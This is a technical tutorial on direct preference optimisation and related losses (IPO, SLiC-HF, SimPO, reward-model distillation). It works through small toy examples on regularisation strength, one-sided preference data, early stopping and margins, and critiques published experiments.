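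The match is close only because of the particular reference policy chosen. If A and B swap their reference probabilities, the two ratios require β values of about 2.4 and 0.55, so no single value comes close to satisfying both. In general, DPO can return a Bradley-Terry annotator's p* only if π_ref is proportional to p*^(1 − 1/β). A uniform reference policy meets this condition at β = 1. It is a poor choice for a test because DPO would recover p* exactly, and the experiment would not show the influence of the reference policy.

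Dumoulin and colleagues also give a variant that can recover p* from a Bradley-Terry annotator with any reference policy. It sets f to 1/α and g to (1 − 1/α) log π_ref, where α is a number above zero. Its optimum is a weighted geometric mean,

π ∝ π_ref^(1 − α) · p*^α.

In terms of the log-ratio gap h, the loss on a pair is

−log σ( h/α + log( π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l) ) ).

This is the DPO loss with β = 1/α, plus one term that training does not change. In the three-outcome example, α = 0.5 gives (0.40, 0.34, 0.26), and α = 1 gives p*. Dumoulin and colleagues also checked this formula on the two-peaked density, and the trained and predicted curves again agreed.

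The distribution p* may not be the right goal. Someone who prefers A to C six times in seven might not want a model that answers C a tenth of the time. Theorem 2 shows how to recover the annotator's distribution, but the experimenter has to decide whether a good policy should match it.

### When the best policy favours the rejected response

At β = 4, the best policy produces C more often than A, although the annotator usually prefers A. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the condition under which this happens. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the best policy satisfies

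log( π(y_w) / π(y_l) ) = log( π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l) ) + (r(y_w) − r(y_l)) / β.

If the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, the reward term cannot offset this preference. For A and C at β = 4, the reference contributes −0.92 and the reward only 0.45. The order reverses once β exceeds about 1.71 for A and B, 1.96 for A and C, and 2.15 for B and C. An experimenter can calculate these thresholds before training to avoid mistaking a correct result for a failure.

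The three-outcome example does not support Yang and colleagues' further claim that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives whenever this happens. With exact preference probabilities, the DPO loss on A and C is lowest when σ(βh) equals 6/7, whichever response the policy favours overall. At β = 4 this gives h = 0.45, the same gap as in the best policy for RLHF. Both methods therefore have the same optimum, which favours C. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck because its gradients weaken during training, but that is a separate claim about optimisation, which a training run can test.

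The condition may matter a good deal in practice. Yang and colleagues report a violation rate of 45.5% on their conference poster. The rate depends on β, because a larger β makes the reward less likely to outweigh the reference policy's preference. They propose adding a margin to the loss so that the preferred response always ranks higher.

### Preferences as evidence for changing the reference policy

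Another way to calculate the correct result is to start with the desired policy and work out which labels would lead DPO to it. This is the approach of Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*. Given a reference policy π_ref and a target π*, they define

q(y) = ( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the ratios over all responses. They call q the differential information distribution. If the target in the running example is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the ratios are 3, 1 and 0.2, and q is (0.71, 0.24, 0.05).

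The name comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose we know only that a response came from the reference policy, and then learn that it has a certain property, such as being safe. If that property is 15 times as likely for A as for C, and three times as likely for A as for B, the updated probabilities are the target π*. The factor q represents the evidence behind this update.

Won and colleagues construct pairs that contain this evidence without having an annotator compare the responses. They draw the preferred response from π_ref and the rejected one from another policy, π_l. If a pair contains A and C, the probability that A is the preferred response is

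π_ref(A) π_l(C) / ( π_ref(A) π_l(C) + π_ref(C) π_l(A) ).

Dividing the top and bottom by π_l(A) π_l(C) turns this into the Bradley-Terry rule for a distribution proportional to π_ref/π_l. DPO will therefore reach the target if π_ref/π_l is proportional to (π*/π_ref)^β, or equivalently if

π_l ∝ π_ref · (π_ref / π*)^β.

In the running example with β = 1, the rejected responses should be A 2% of the time, B 10% and C 87%. The preferred responses come from the reference policy, so half of them are C. Training on these pairs nevertheless reduces the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.1, because C is more common among the rejected responses.

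Practitioners disagree about whether rejected responses should be much worse than the preferred ones or only slightly worse. Under the formula, the right amount of contrast depends on both β and the target. If the target stays the same but β is 0.1, the rejected responses should be A 17% of the time, B 28% and C 55%, which is close to the reference policy. Won and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can use the formula directly on a language model, because it requires knowing the target policy.

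They also try to show that the required relationship between the three policies is natural. They argue that it follows if the target separates preferred from rejected responses by a much larger margin than the reference policy does, and the reference policy does so by a much larger margin than π_l. However, their proof relies on preference probabilities close to one, which barely constrain the underlying ratios. For example, score differences of 10 and 20 both give probabilities above 0.9999. So even if the ordering is natural, it does not establish the exact proportionality that the theorem needs.

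### A test with 32 classes

To test the theory, Won and colleagues used a softmax policy over 32 classes, with one logit for each. They drew the reference logits from a standard normal distribution and divided them by τ to get the target logits. The target is flatter than the reference policy when τ is above one and sharper when τ is below one. For π_l, they doubled the reference logits and subtracted the target logits, which satisfies the required relationship with β = 1.

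The first experiment used the direct loss instead of DPO, with log π as the reward. The theory predicts that this should recover q, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between q and the trained policy did approach zero. This supports the claim that the pairs contain the ratio of target to reference.

They then compared DPO with four other methods:

- SLiC, which uses a hinge loss
- ORPO, which combines ordinary fine-tuning with a comparison of odds
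- SimPO, which uses a margin and no reference policy
- Cal-DPO, which adds a calibration term to DPO

The comparison covered 16 settings for SLiC, 4 for ORPO, 12 for SimPO and 5 for Cal-DPO. It used the setting for each method that came closest to the target at any point in training. DPO still had the smallest divergence from the target for every τ tested.

Won and colleagues built the data to satisfy DPO's assumption and gave DPO the correct β, so one could object that it was bound to win. A short calculation shows that some of the other methods had little chance. At τ = 4, the target's logits are a quarter of the reference logits, but the logits of q are −0.75 times the reference logits, so q ranks the classes in the opposite order to the target. A loss that uses log π without a reference policy moves the policy towards q, or towards a flatter or sharper version of it. If we ignore its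 margin, SimPO therefore has an optimum that ranks the classes in the wrong order, and changing its β cannot correct this.

The objection is right about the ranking of methods. With a Bradley-Terry annotator and p* as the target, the direct loss would perform best and DPO at β = 1 would not reach the target, as in the table above. A fairer comparison would include data that fit each method's assumptions and data that fit none of them.

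The experiment was still worth doing because DPO could have failed if there was a mistake in the derivation or the code, or if the optimiser did not reach the minimum. DPO did not fail, and the test also shows that these losses are not interchangeable. This is easy to miss on language models, where Gorbatovski and colleagues found that careful tuning removed many of the reported differences. But Won and colleagues fixed the random seed, so they did not show how much the results vary between runs.

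They also describe DPO's log-ratio as the only reward that recovers the target from such data. This applies to rewards used in the Bradley-Terry loss, and other losses can have the same optimum. For example, *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) generalises the DPO loss by treating the problem as estimating a likelihood ratio. The ratio uniquely identifies the target policy, so several losses that estimate the ratio can recover that policy.

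Researchers also disagree about which policy preference training should aim for. Yun, Kim and colleagues argue in *Alignment as Distribution Learning* that the usual RLHF objective lacks a theoretical justification and encourages deterministic solutions, a problem that DPO inherits. They instead explicitly model how preferences carry information about the target language model. The three-outcome example illustrates the concern about deterministic solutions, since nearly all the probability goes to A when β is small.

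### What real preference data seem to contain

Won and colleagues asked whether real preference datasets are better understood as describing the target policy or its ratio to the reference policy. They trained Mistral 7B on two datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro, using standard DPO and a version that replaced β log(π/π_ref) with β log π. They tried four values of β between 0.02 and 0.2 and scored the responses to 1,000 test prompts with a separate reward model. Standard DPO achieved higher rewards on both datasets, so they concluded that the preferences are better understood as describing the ratio.

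The evidence for this is indirect. Removing the reference policy from the loss also removes something that keeps the policy close to fluent text, which could lower the rewards regardless of what the labels mean. A higher reward also does not mean that a policy is closer to the target, as the policy that always answers A illustrates.

Any Bradley-Terry preferences can be described as the ratio of a target policy to the reference policy. For any p* and β, one can define the target as π_ref · p*^(1/β), divided by its total, and the labels then contain this ratio by definition. The labels therefore cannot be used to determine whether the target is the policy people want.

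### Entropy and falling likelihoods

The probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training, an effect called likelihood displacement. Won and colleagues link it to the entropy of q, a measure of how widely q spreads its probability. If q has higher entropy than the reference policy, they expect training to spread probability more widely and lower the peaks where preferred responses tend to lie. If q has lower entropy, they expect training to concentrate probability on responses that were already likely.

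Their measurements on real data fit the prediction. They estimated the entropy for each of the four β values by training a policy with β log π as the reward. On UltraFeedback, the estimates ranged from 464 to 696 nats (units based on natural logarithms), compared with about 374 for the reference policy. On Magpie-Pro, they ranged from 694 to 882, compared with 418. The probability of preferred responses fell during DPO training on both datasets. However, these entropies are for whole responses, so a policy can have a higher entropy just because it writes longer answers.

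The theory is less reliable on a small testbed. Suppose training slightly sharpens the reference policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) by raising each probability to the power 1.25 and rescaling. Then q is (0.30, 0.33, 0.37), which has higher entropy than the reference policy even though the trained policy is more concentrated. Won and colleagues call their argument qualitative, and it assumes that responses with almost no probability under the reference policy also have almost none under q. This three-outcome example has no such responses.

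Likelihoods can fall without high entropy, too. When the preferred responses come from the reference policy, as in their construction, the average log-probability of those responses must be lower under any other policy. At the optimum, it falls by exactly KL(π_ref ‖ π*). With the target (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the fall is about 0.58, even though the entropy is only 0.73 for q and 1.03 for the reference policy. *Differential Information Distribution*, the October 2025 revision of the paper by Won and colleagues, attributes changes in likelihood to the relationship between the policies and uses entropy mainly to explain which abilities improve.

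The original version tested that link with DPO-PG, a method that raises the probability of preferred responses without raising that of rejected ones. DPO-PG gave q a lower entropy than standard DPO did in most comparisons. On Mistral 7B trained on the Magpie-G27 dataset, DPO-PG won 24.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of general instruction-following, while DPO won between 25.4% and 30.0%, depending on β. DPO-PG did better than DPO on a set of eight question-answering benchmarks. The revised version reports the same broad pattern and adds experiments with Qwen3-4B.

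On Magpie-Pro, the DPO run at β = 0.1 does not fit the pattern. It had the lowest estimated entropy, 236 nats compared with 264 for DPO-PG, but also the highest Arena-Hard score, 23.4%. Won and colleagues treat the entropy estimate as an outlier because the policy they trained to estimate it agreed with the theory on only 28.1% of prompts, the lowest figure of any run. That is a fair reason to distrust the estimate, but the low agreement also shows how hard q is to measure on a language model. DPO-PG changes the whole course of training as well as the entropy, so these comparisons cannot show that entropy itself causes the difference in abilities.

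## How to test the regularisation strength

In the β sweeps described so far, the annotator chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry rule. Every outcome won some comparisons, and a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference policy, as the formula predicts. A larger β may not have this effect when one outcome wins every recorded comparison, so a test of the regularisation strength should also include such data.

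### When one response always wins

Suppose the data compare only two outcomes, y1 and y2, and y1 won every time. The DPO loss is then −log σ(βh), which keeps falling towards zero as the gap h grows, but never reaches it. The loss drops to 0.01 at a gap of about 46 when β = 0.1, and at a gap of about 0.46 when β = 10. Since a larger gap always lowers the loss, the best policy at any β never produces y2.

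A sample can show y1 winning every comparison even if the annotator sometimes prefers y2. If y1 has an 80% chance of winning each comparison, the correct gap is (log 4)/β, or 1.39 at β = 1. But y1 wins all of three comparisons with probability 0.51, and all of ten with probability 0.11. The correct gap can't be recovered from such a sample.

Language-model data are often more extreme. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) points out that some public datasets have only two responses and one label for each prompt, so every pair is one-sided. If the model could set each probability freely, the policy with the lowest DPO loss would not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

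RLHF has the same problem in theory, since a reward model can fit one-sided labels perfectly only if the difference in reward is infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is smaller in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces the weakness to how RLHF and DPO value a preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference between two responses is the log-odds of winning, log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the first beats the second. Raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. The reward difference grows without limit as q approaches one, so it can outweigh a divergence penalty of any fixed strength.

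### How IPO sets a finite target

IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself. Let w(y) be the win rate of y, meaning the probability that it beats an opponent drawn from the proposal distribution μ. IPO looks for the policy that maximises

E[w(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over outcomes drawn from π. This is the RLHF objective with w as the reward and τ in place of β, so the earlier solution applies:

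π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/τ).

The best gap between any two outcomes is therefore (w(y) − w(y′))/τ. This gap cannot exceed 1/τ, because win rates lie between zero and one.

The learner doesn't know the win rates, only which outcome won each comparison. A natural loss would be the squared difference between h and the best gap, but this contains the unknown w(y) − w(y′). Azar and colleagues prove that, when both outcomes come independently from μ, replacing w(y) − w(y′) with a recorded result I, which is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost, changes the loss only by a constant. This works because h is a difference of two terms, one for each outcome, and averaging I over the opponents of y gives w(y).

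Each comparison can then be used in both orders. With the winner first, the gap is h and the target is 1/τ. With the loser first, the gap is −h and the target is zero. Averaging the two squared errors gives

½ [ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so dropping it leaves the IPO loss, (h − 1/(2τ))². If the gap h grows past 1/(2τ), the loss rises again.

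You can check the effect of the regularisation strength τ by hand with two outcomes, y1 and y2, when the reference policy and proposal distribution are both uniform. If y1 always beats y2, its win rate is 0.75, because half of its opponents are copies of itself, which it beats half the time by convention. The win rate of y2 is 0.25. The best policy therefore gives y1 a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10. DPO's optimum gives y1 a probability of 1 at all three settings.

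IPO can still overfit a small sample, but the error has a limit. If y1 truly wins 80% of the time, the correct gap for IPO is 0.3/τ. If y1 wins every comparison in the sample, IPO fits a gap of 0.5/τ instead.

Because IPO's target is finite, a policy can have zero loss on a pair and still rank the two responses wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability. In the three-outcome testbed, the reference policy favours C over A by 0.92. If the data contained only comparisons of A and C, and A won them all, C would still be more probable than A at any τ above 0.55.

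An outcome's win rate also depends on which outcomes it is compared with. Dumoulin and colleagues ran IPO on the two-peaked density at τ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. With uniformly drawn pairs and a Bradley-Terry annotator, the top of the left peak wins about 94% of its comparisons and the top of the right peak about 89%, since most of the outcomes they are compared with come from the nearly empty parts of the interval. The left peak of the best policy should therefore be only 1.05 times as high as the right at τ = 1, 1.11 times at τ = 0.5 and 1.67 times at τ = 0.1. For DPO at β = 1, the ratio is 2.67 and does not depend on how often each pair is compared. Anyone who changes the proposal distribution during an IPO experiment has to recalculate the target.

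### The three-action experiments

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on bandit problems with three actions, using policies with one logit per action. They trained every policy for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement. They repeated each setting with ten seeds, and the confidence intervals were too narrow to see on the plots.

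The first dataset contains three comparisons: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. DPO ended with nearly all the probability on A at every regularisation strength tested, while IPO did so only when the regularisation was weak.

The IPO result is a good first test for new code because it can be calculated exactly. The loss has a target of 1/(2τ) for all three gaps, but they can't all meet it, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The loss is lowest when the gaps between neighbours are 1/(3τ) and the gap between A and C is 2/(3τ). Starting from a uniform reference policy, the probability of A should end at 0.96 when τ is 0.1, 0.45 when τ is 1 and 0.34 when τ is 10.

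### An unobserved action

In the second experiment, the third action never wins. In a large space of responses, many will appear only once or twice, and some of those will lose every time. Azar and colleagues argue that a policy should stay near its reference on such responses because there is so little evidence about them. They report that DPO pushed the third action's probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it gradually as τ decreased.

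The dataset printed in the paper can't produce this result. It has two comparisons, one in which A beats B and one in which B beats A, and C doesn't appear at all. The DPO loss is therefore

−½ log σ(βh) − ½ log σ(−βh),

where h is the gap between A and B. The logit of C isn't in this formula, so its gradient is exactly zero. The loss is lowest at h = 0, where training begins, so apart from small fluctuations caused by the batches, the policy should stay at the reference. The same is true of IPO, whose two squared errors also balance at h = 0.

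Azar and colleagues posted the paper in October 2023, revised it that November, and published the conference version in 2024. The preprint and the conference version print the same two comparisons, so publication didn't introduce or correct a slip here. An appendix gives the general reason for doubt, which is that infinitely many policies minimise the loss if the compared pairs leave out an action.

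The most likely explanation is a missing comparison. Adding one in which B beats C gives the behaviour the paper describes and still leaves A and C uncompared, as the text says they were. DPO would then move towards probabilities of 0.5 for A and B and zero for C at every β. IPO would keep A and B equal and set the gap between B and C to 1/(2τ), so C would end at 0.32 when τ is 10, 0.23 when τ is 1 and 0.003 when τ is 0.1. This is a guess about what the experimenters ran, but the claim about actions that always lose is correct either way, unlike the claim about actions that nobody compared.

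### Four actions with a cycle

The conference version adds a test with four actions. Each entry in this table is the probability that the row action beats the column action.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first three actions form a cycle in which y1 usually beats y2, y2 usually beats y3 and y3 usually beats y1. The fourth action, y4, beats each of the others three times in four. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO chose y4 while DPO chose y1, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99 in the first row. They also report that as the regularisation grew stronger, IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy but DPO did not.

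A hand calculation agrees with the IPO result. The average of each row is that action's win rate against a uniform opponent. y4 has the highest average, 0.69, compared with 0.50 for y1. At τ = 0.1, IPO's best policy gives y4 a probability of 0.78.

The DPO result is harder to explain. At the minimum of the DPO loss, each action's predicted wins equal its recorded wins, so if all pairs are equally common, an action with more wins must have a higher reward. If each action is compared once with every other, y4 wins 2.25 times on average and y1 wins 1.49 times. Solving for the rewards of y1 to y4 gives −0.02, −0.54, −0.27 and 0.83, so at β = 0.1 DPO should give y4 more than 99.9% of the probability. At high β, DPO should return towards the reference policy, because no entry in the table is zero or one. At β = 10, y4 should have a probability of 0.27.

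Uneven sampling could account for the difference. If comparisons of y1 with y2 vastly outnumbered the rest, DPO would rank y1 first, but the paper doesn't describe such an imbalance. Until someone reproduces the result and records how the comparisons were sampled, it is weak evidence that the two losses disagree about the best action. The argument about one-sided comparisons doesn't depend on this result.

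### Six losses on the same three comparisons

Tang and colleagues reran the ordered dataset with six losses, each a function of z = βh, and kept the training set-up the same. Three of the losses moved the policy to A even at β = 1, and the other three kept it closer to the uniform reference policy. The last column of the table is a hand calculation of where the policy should go if training takes small steps from the reference.

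| Loss | Formula | Slope at large gaps | Limit at β = 1 (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | Negative, shrinking | (1, 0, 0) |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | Negative, shrinking | (1, 0, 0) |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^z)² | Negative, shrinking | (1, 0, 0) |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | Zero | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | Zero | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) |
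| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | Positive | (0.56, 0.29, 0.15) |

If the slope of the loss stays negative once the gap is large, training keeps widening the gap, though ever more slowly. If the slope is zero, training stops. Only the squared loss pushes the gap back down when it overshoots.

The experiment therefore groups together two different kinds of restraint. The squared loss has a single best policy. The hinge and the truncated quadratic are zero for every policy whose gaps are large enough, including the policy that always answers A. They keep the policy near the reference only because training starts there and stops at the first policy with zero loss. A second run, started from a policy that already strongly favours A, can separate the two cases. The policy should move back towards the reference under the squared loss and stay put under the other two.

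Tang and colleagues note that real preferences are almost never deterministic, and that the first three losses behave reasonably well in that case. But a dataset with one label for each pair looks deterministic even when the annotators' preferences are not.

Near the reference policy, DPO at a given β behaves like IPO at τ = β/4, which gives a way to compare settings across the two losses. In the three-outcome testbed with random labels, DPO's optimum at β = 1 is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19), and IPO's at τ = 0.25, with uniformly drawn pairs, is (0.42, 0.35, 0.23). The match improves as the regularisation in both losses gets stronger. Comparing DPO at β = 1 with IPO at τ = 1 would greatly overstate how close IPO stays to the reference policy, because τ = 1 corresponds to a β of about 4.

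### The two ends of the dial

A sweep should also establish which policies lie at the two extremes. Hu and colleagues propose two criteria, both of which require the policy to approach π_ref as the regularisation strength grows. As the strength shrinks, the strong interpolation criterion requires the policy to approach p*, the distribution behind the annotator's Bradley-Terry choices, while the weak criterion requires it to approach the policy that always gives the annotator's favourite response.

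DPO satisfies the weak criterion if every preference probability lies strictly between zero and one, and IPO satisfies it without that condition. Neither satisfies the strong criterion. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss can satisfy it if the loss depends on the policy only through the difference between f(π/π_ref) for the preferred response and f(π/π_ref) for the rejected one, where f is an increasing function. DPO fails because, by its product formula, only one reference policy leads to p* at any given β.

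One paper tested this using three responses with p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), as in the running example, and a reference policy of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). At a regularisation strength of 0.00001, DPO, IPO and a DPO variant based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence all converged to the favourite response. The policy trained with the paper's own loss came close to p*.

That setting is extreme. DPO's optimal gap between A and B would be about 69,000, which no ordinary run would reach, although the probability of A rounds to one long before then. At β = 1, DPO's optimum for the same problem is (0.63, 0.32, 0.05), which is fairly close to p*. As β falls, the policy follows a path as smooth as any from the reference, passing near p* and continuing to the favourite response. The objection is to where the path ends, which is a fault if one wants p* but not if one wants the highest reward. Once the penalty disappears,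 maximising the RLHF objective means maximising reward.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) develops the alternative further and sweeps the strength from very small to very large on the same three responses. One of its two losses adds a penalty, λ KL(π_ref ‖ π), to a Bradley-Terry loss on the raw probabilities π. This loss leads to p* when λ is near zero, because the Bradley-Terry term dominates, and to π_ref when λ is large, because the penalty dominates. The other loss fits the policy's pairwise probabilities to a weighted average of the annotator's and the reference policy's.

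The separate penalty also solves the problem of one-sided comparisons. If y1 always beats y2 and the reference policy is uniform, setting the derivative of the first loss to zero gives y1 a probability of

(2 + λ) / (2 + 2λ).

This is 0.95 at λ = 0.1, 0.75 at λ = 1 and 0.55 at λ = 10. A policy that never produced y2 would have an infinite penalty, because the divergence is measured from the reference policy to the trained one.

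A loss can pass the interpolation test on random labels and fail on one-sided ones, so a sweep should include both. For example, the variant by Dumoulin and colleagues whose optimum is a weighted geometric mean of π_ref and p* also meets the strong criterion, since its weight α moves the optimum from one to the other. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to it because its loss contains an additional term in π_ref. But it keeps DPO's logistic curve, so its gap is still unbounded with one-sided comparisons.

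### Keeping what is already right

Hu, He and Wipf add a second requirement that if the reference policy already equals p* on some prompts but is wrong on others, training should correct it on the second group without making it worse on the first. They prove that DPO, IPO and similar methods can't do this, because they apply the same regularisation to every prompt.

The first half of the claim is easy to confirm on the "good" prompt, where π_ref and p* are both (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and DPO at β = 1 moves the policy to (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). DPO increases the preference for A because the labels rank A above B, even though the reference policy already favours A by the right amount.

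On the "bad" prompt, p* is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and the reference policy is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The annotator has no preference between A and C, so the best DPO gap between them is zero and A remains three times as likely as C at every β. DPO changes only the probability of B, which was already correct. With exact labels, no value of β brings DPO closer to p* on this prompt, so the example can't demonstrate a trade-off between the two prompts. A reference policy that ranked the responses in the wrong order would make a fairer test.

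### If training stops early

In practice, DPO training stops before the loss reaches its limit. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can reduce the overfitting. Hu and colleagues cite such constraints to explain why real DPO models still resemble their reference policies, more so at higher β. The size of this effect can be calculated for two outcomes.

Let y1 win every comparison and give each outcome its own logit. Gradient descent raises the logit of y1 at a rate of βσ(−βh) and lowers that of y2 at the same rate. If t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and the steps are small, the gap follows

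dh/dt = 2β σ(−βh).

Substituting z = βh turns this into (1 + e^z) dz = 2β² dt. Integrating from z = 0 gives

z + e^z − 1 = 2β² t.

After long training the exponential dominates the left side, and the gap is approximately

h ≈ (1/β) log(2β² t).

It grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of the training time, and a larger β slows it down. The exact equation gives these gaps:

| β | t = 1 | t = 100 | t = 10,000 |
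|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 7.92 | 52.8 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 5.28 | 9.90 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.45 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, t = 100 corresponds to 10,000 steps. If the reference policy is uniform, y1 then has a probability of 0.73 at β = 10 and 0.995 at β = 1. Reaching 0.99 at β = 10 would require training until t is about 4.5 × 10^17. So although β doesn't affect the final result, it has a very large effect on the result after any practical amount of training.

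Early in training, the gap is roughly βt, so the smallest β moves the policy least, as the first column shows. An experimenter who sweeps β with only very short runs could wrongly conclude that lowering β strengthens the regularisation.

These formulas apply to plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, which offsets much of the slowing and helps explain why DPO went so far in the runs by Azar and colleagues. An experiment on early stopping should therefore use the same optimiser as the final training.

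Recording the gap at steps spaced by factors of ten shows whether β or training time is limiting a policy. Under gradient descent on one-sided labels, late in training, the DPO gap grows by about 2.3/β for each tenfold increase in steps and never levels off. With IPO, the gap in the same problem is (1 − e^(−4t))/(2τ), so it is within 2% of its final value by t = 1, whatever τ is.

Early stopping also weakens the argument that DPO solves the RLHF problem, because that argument assumes training reaches the minimum. A policy stopped early may still be good, but the formula for the population optimum no longer describes it. On a summarisation task, Tang and colleagues found that the divergence at a given β depended on how long they trained. Hu and colleagues tested another common constraint by adding the same weight-decay penalty to DPO and to RLHF with the true reward. The two trained policies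 were almost identical without the penalty, but moved considerably further apart as it grew.

### Restoring the reward model

If the regularised reward model is what protects RLHF, one remedy is to bring it back without bringing back reinforcement learning. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* gives the same diagnosis as Azar and colleagues. Reward-model distillation first fits a reward r to the comparisons, with some restraint on its size. It then trains the policy to reproduce the differences in reward by minimising the average of

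( βh − (r(y) − r(y′)) )².

If the pairs cover all the outcomes, the policy proportional to π_ref exp(r/β) minimises the objective. If the rewards are finite, the gaps are too, and β again determines their size.

You can build a simple reward model by adding one imaginary win for each side of every pair before fitting the Bradley-Terry rule. An outcome that won all three comparisons then has estimated odds of 4 to 1 and a reward advantage of 1.39. The last column below shows the results for the ordered dataset, starting from a uniform reference policy.

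| β or τ | DPO | IPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.964, 0.034, 0.001) | (0.991, 0.009, 0.000) |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.448, 0.321, 0.230) | (0.496, 0.310, 0.194) |
| 10 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.345, 0.333, 0.322) | (0.349, 0.333, 0.318) |

IPO and distillation look similar here because each pair has only one comparison, but they give different results when the amount of evidence varies. IPO's loss is the same as fitting τh to a fixed reward difference of one half for every recorded win, so an outcome that has won 100 comparisons out of 100 gets the same gap as one that has won three out of three. With distillation and the imaginary wins, the reward advantage rises from 1.39 for three wins to 4.62 for 100. The policy therefore moves further from the reference when the evidence is stronger, which seems sensible.

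The number of imaginary wins is another setting to choose. Using ten for each side instead of one would cut the advantage after three straight wins from 1.39 to 0.26, and using none would make it infinite again. Experimenters should therefore repeat a sweep over β at several strengths of the reward model's own regularisation. Otherwise they may attribute to β a regularising effect that comes mostly from the reward model.

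## How to test the margin

Besides the regularisation strength, many preference losses have a setting that controls how far training should separate the two responses in a pair. Papers usually call it a margin, but they also use that word for two other quantities, so it is easy to mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

### Three quantities with one name

In the three-outcome testbed, the annotator's p* gives A a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.1, so the true difference in reward between them, called the reward gap, is log 6, or about 1.79. This gap is a property of the data, and no training setting can change it.

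The log-ratio gap, h, is a property of the policy. It starts at zero, and under DPO it should end at 1.79 when β is 1 and at 0.45 when β is 4.

The target margin, such as δ in SLiC-HF or γ in SimPO, is a number the experimenter chooses before training. It might be 1 for every pair, whether the annotator's preference is strong or weak.

With language models, researchers can only estimate the reward gap, usually with a separate reward model. They often call βh the "implicit" reward margin. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the estimated gap and the implicit margin. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) points out that earlier advice about which pairs to train on is contradictory, because it recommends both pairs with a large estimated gap and pairs with a small implicit margin. A pair with a large gap and a large margin is therefore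 good by the first rule and bad by the second. The paper's own measure favours pairs on which the two quantities differ.

At DPO's optimum, βh equals the reward gap on every pair, so any difference between the two measures how far the policy is from the optimum on that pair.

### The hinge loss in SLiC-HF

The simplest target margin is the one that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used to train summarisation models on human preferences. Their loss is

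max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y_t).

The first term is a hinge loss that shrinks as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. It reaches zero when the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by the margin δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. The second term, weighted by λ, raises the probability of a target text y_t to keep the policy close to the initial model. Zhao and colleagues tried using the summaries from the fine-tuning data and the best of the model's own samples as targets, and found little difference (win rates of 86.2% and 85.5% against human-written summaries).

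The hinge depends on the difference in log-probability, g = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), and not on the reference policy. This difference equals h only when the reference policy is uniform.

Dumoulin and colleagues tested this loss on their density with peaks at −2.5 and 2.5. They tried δ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, each with λ at 0 and 1, and used samples from the reference policy as the target text. They report that δ smooths the learned density unevenly and that λ pulls it towards the reference. They plot these results but leave a theoretical account of the loss to future work, since their theorems cover only the logistic loss. For a small testbed, though, you can work out the optimum by hand.

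### What the hinge does to one pair

Suppose y1 beats y2 with probability q, where q is more than one half, and let g be log π(y1) − log π(y2). The expected loss with λ = 0 is

q max(0, δ − g) + (1 − q) max(0, δ + g).

When g is between −δ and δ, both terms are positive and add up to δ − (2q − 1)g, which falls as g grows. When g is greater than δ, the first term is zero and the second is (1 − q)(δ + g), which rises as g grows. The minimum is therefore at g = δ.

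The probability q affects how steeply the loss falls and rises, but not where it turns. An annotator who prefers y1 51% of the time leads to the same gap as one who prefers it 99% of the time. (If y1 always wins, the loss stays at zero beyond δ, so any larger gap is equally good. If q is exactly one half, any gap between −δ and δ will do.)

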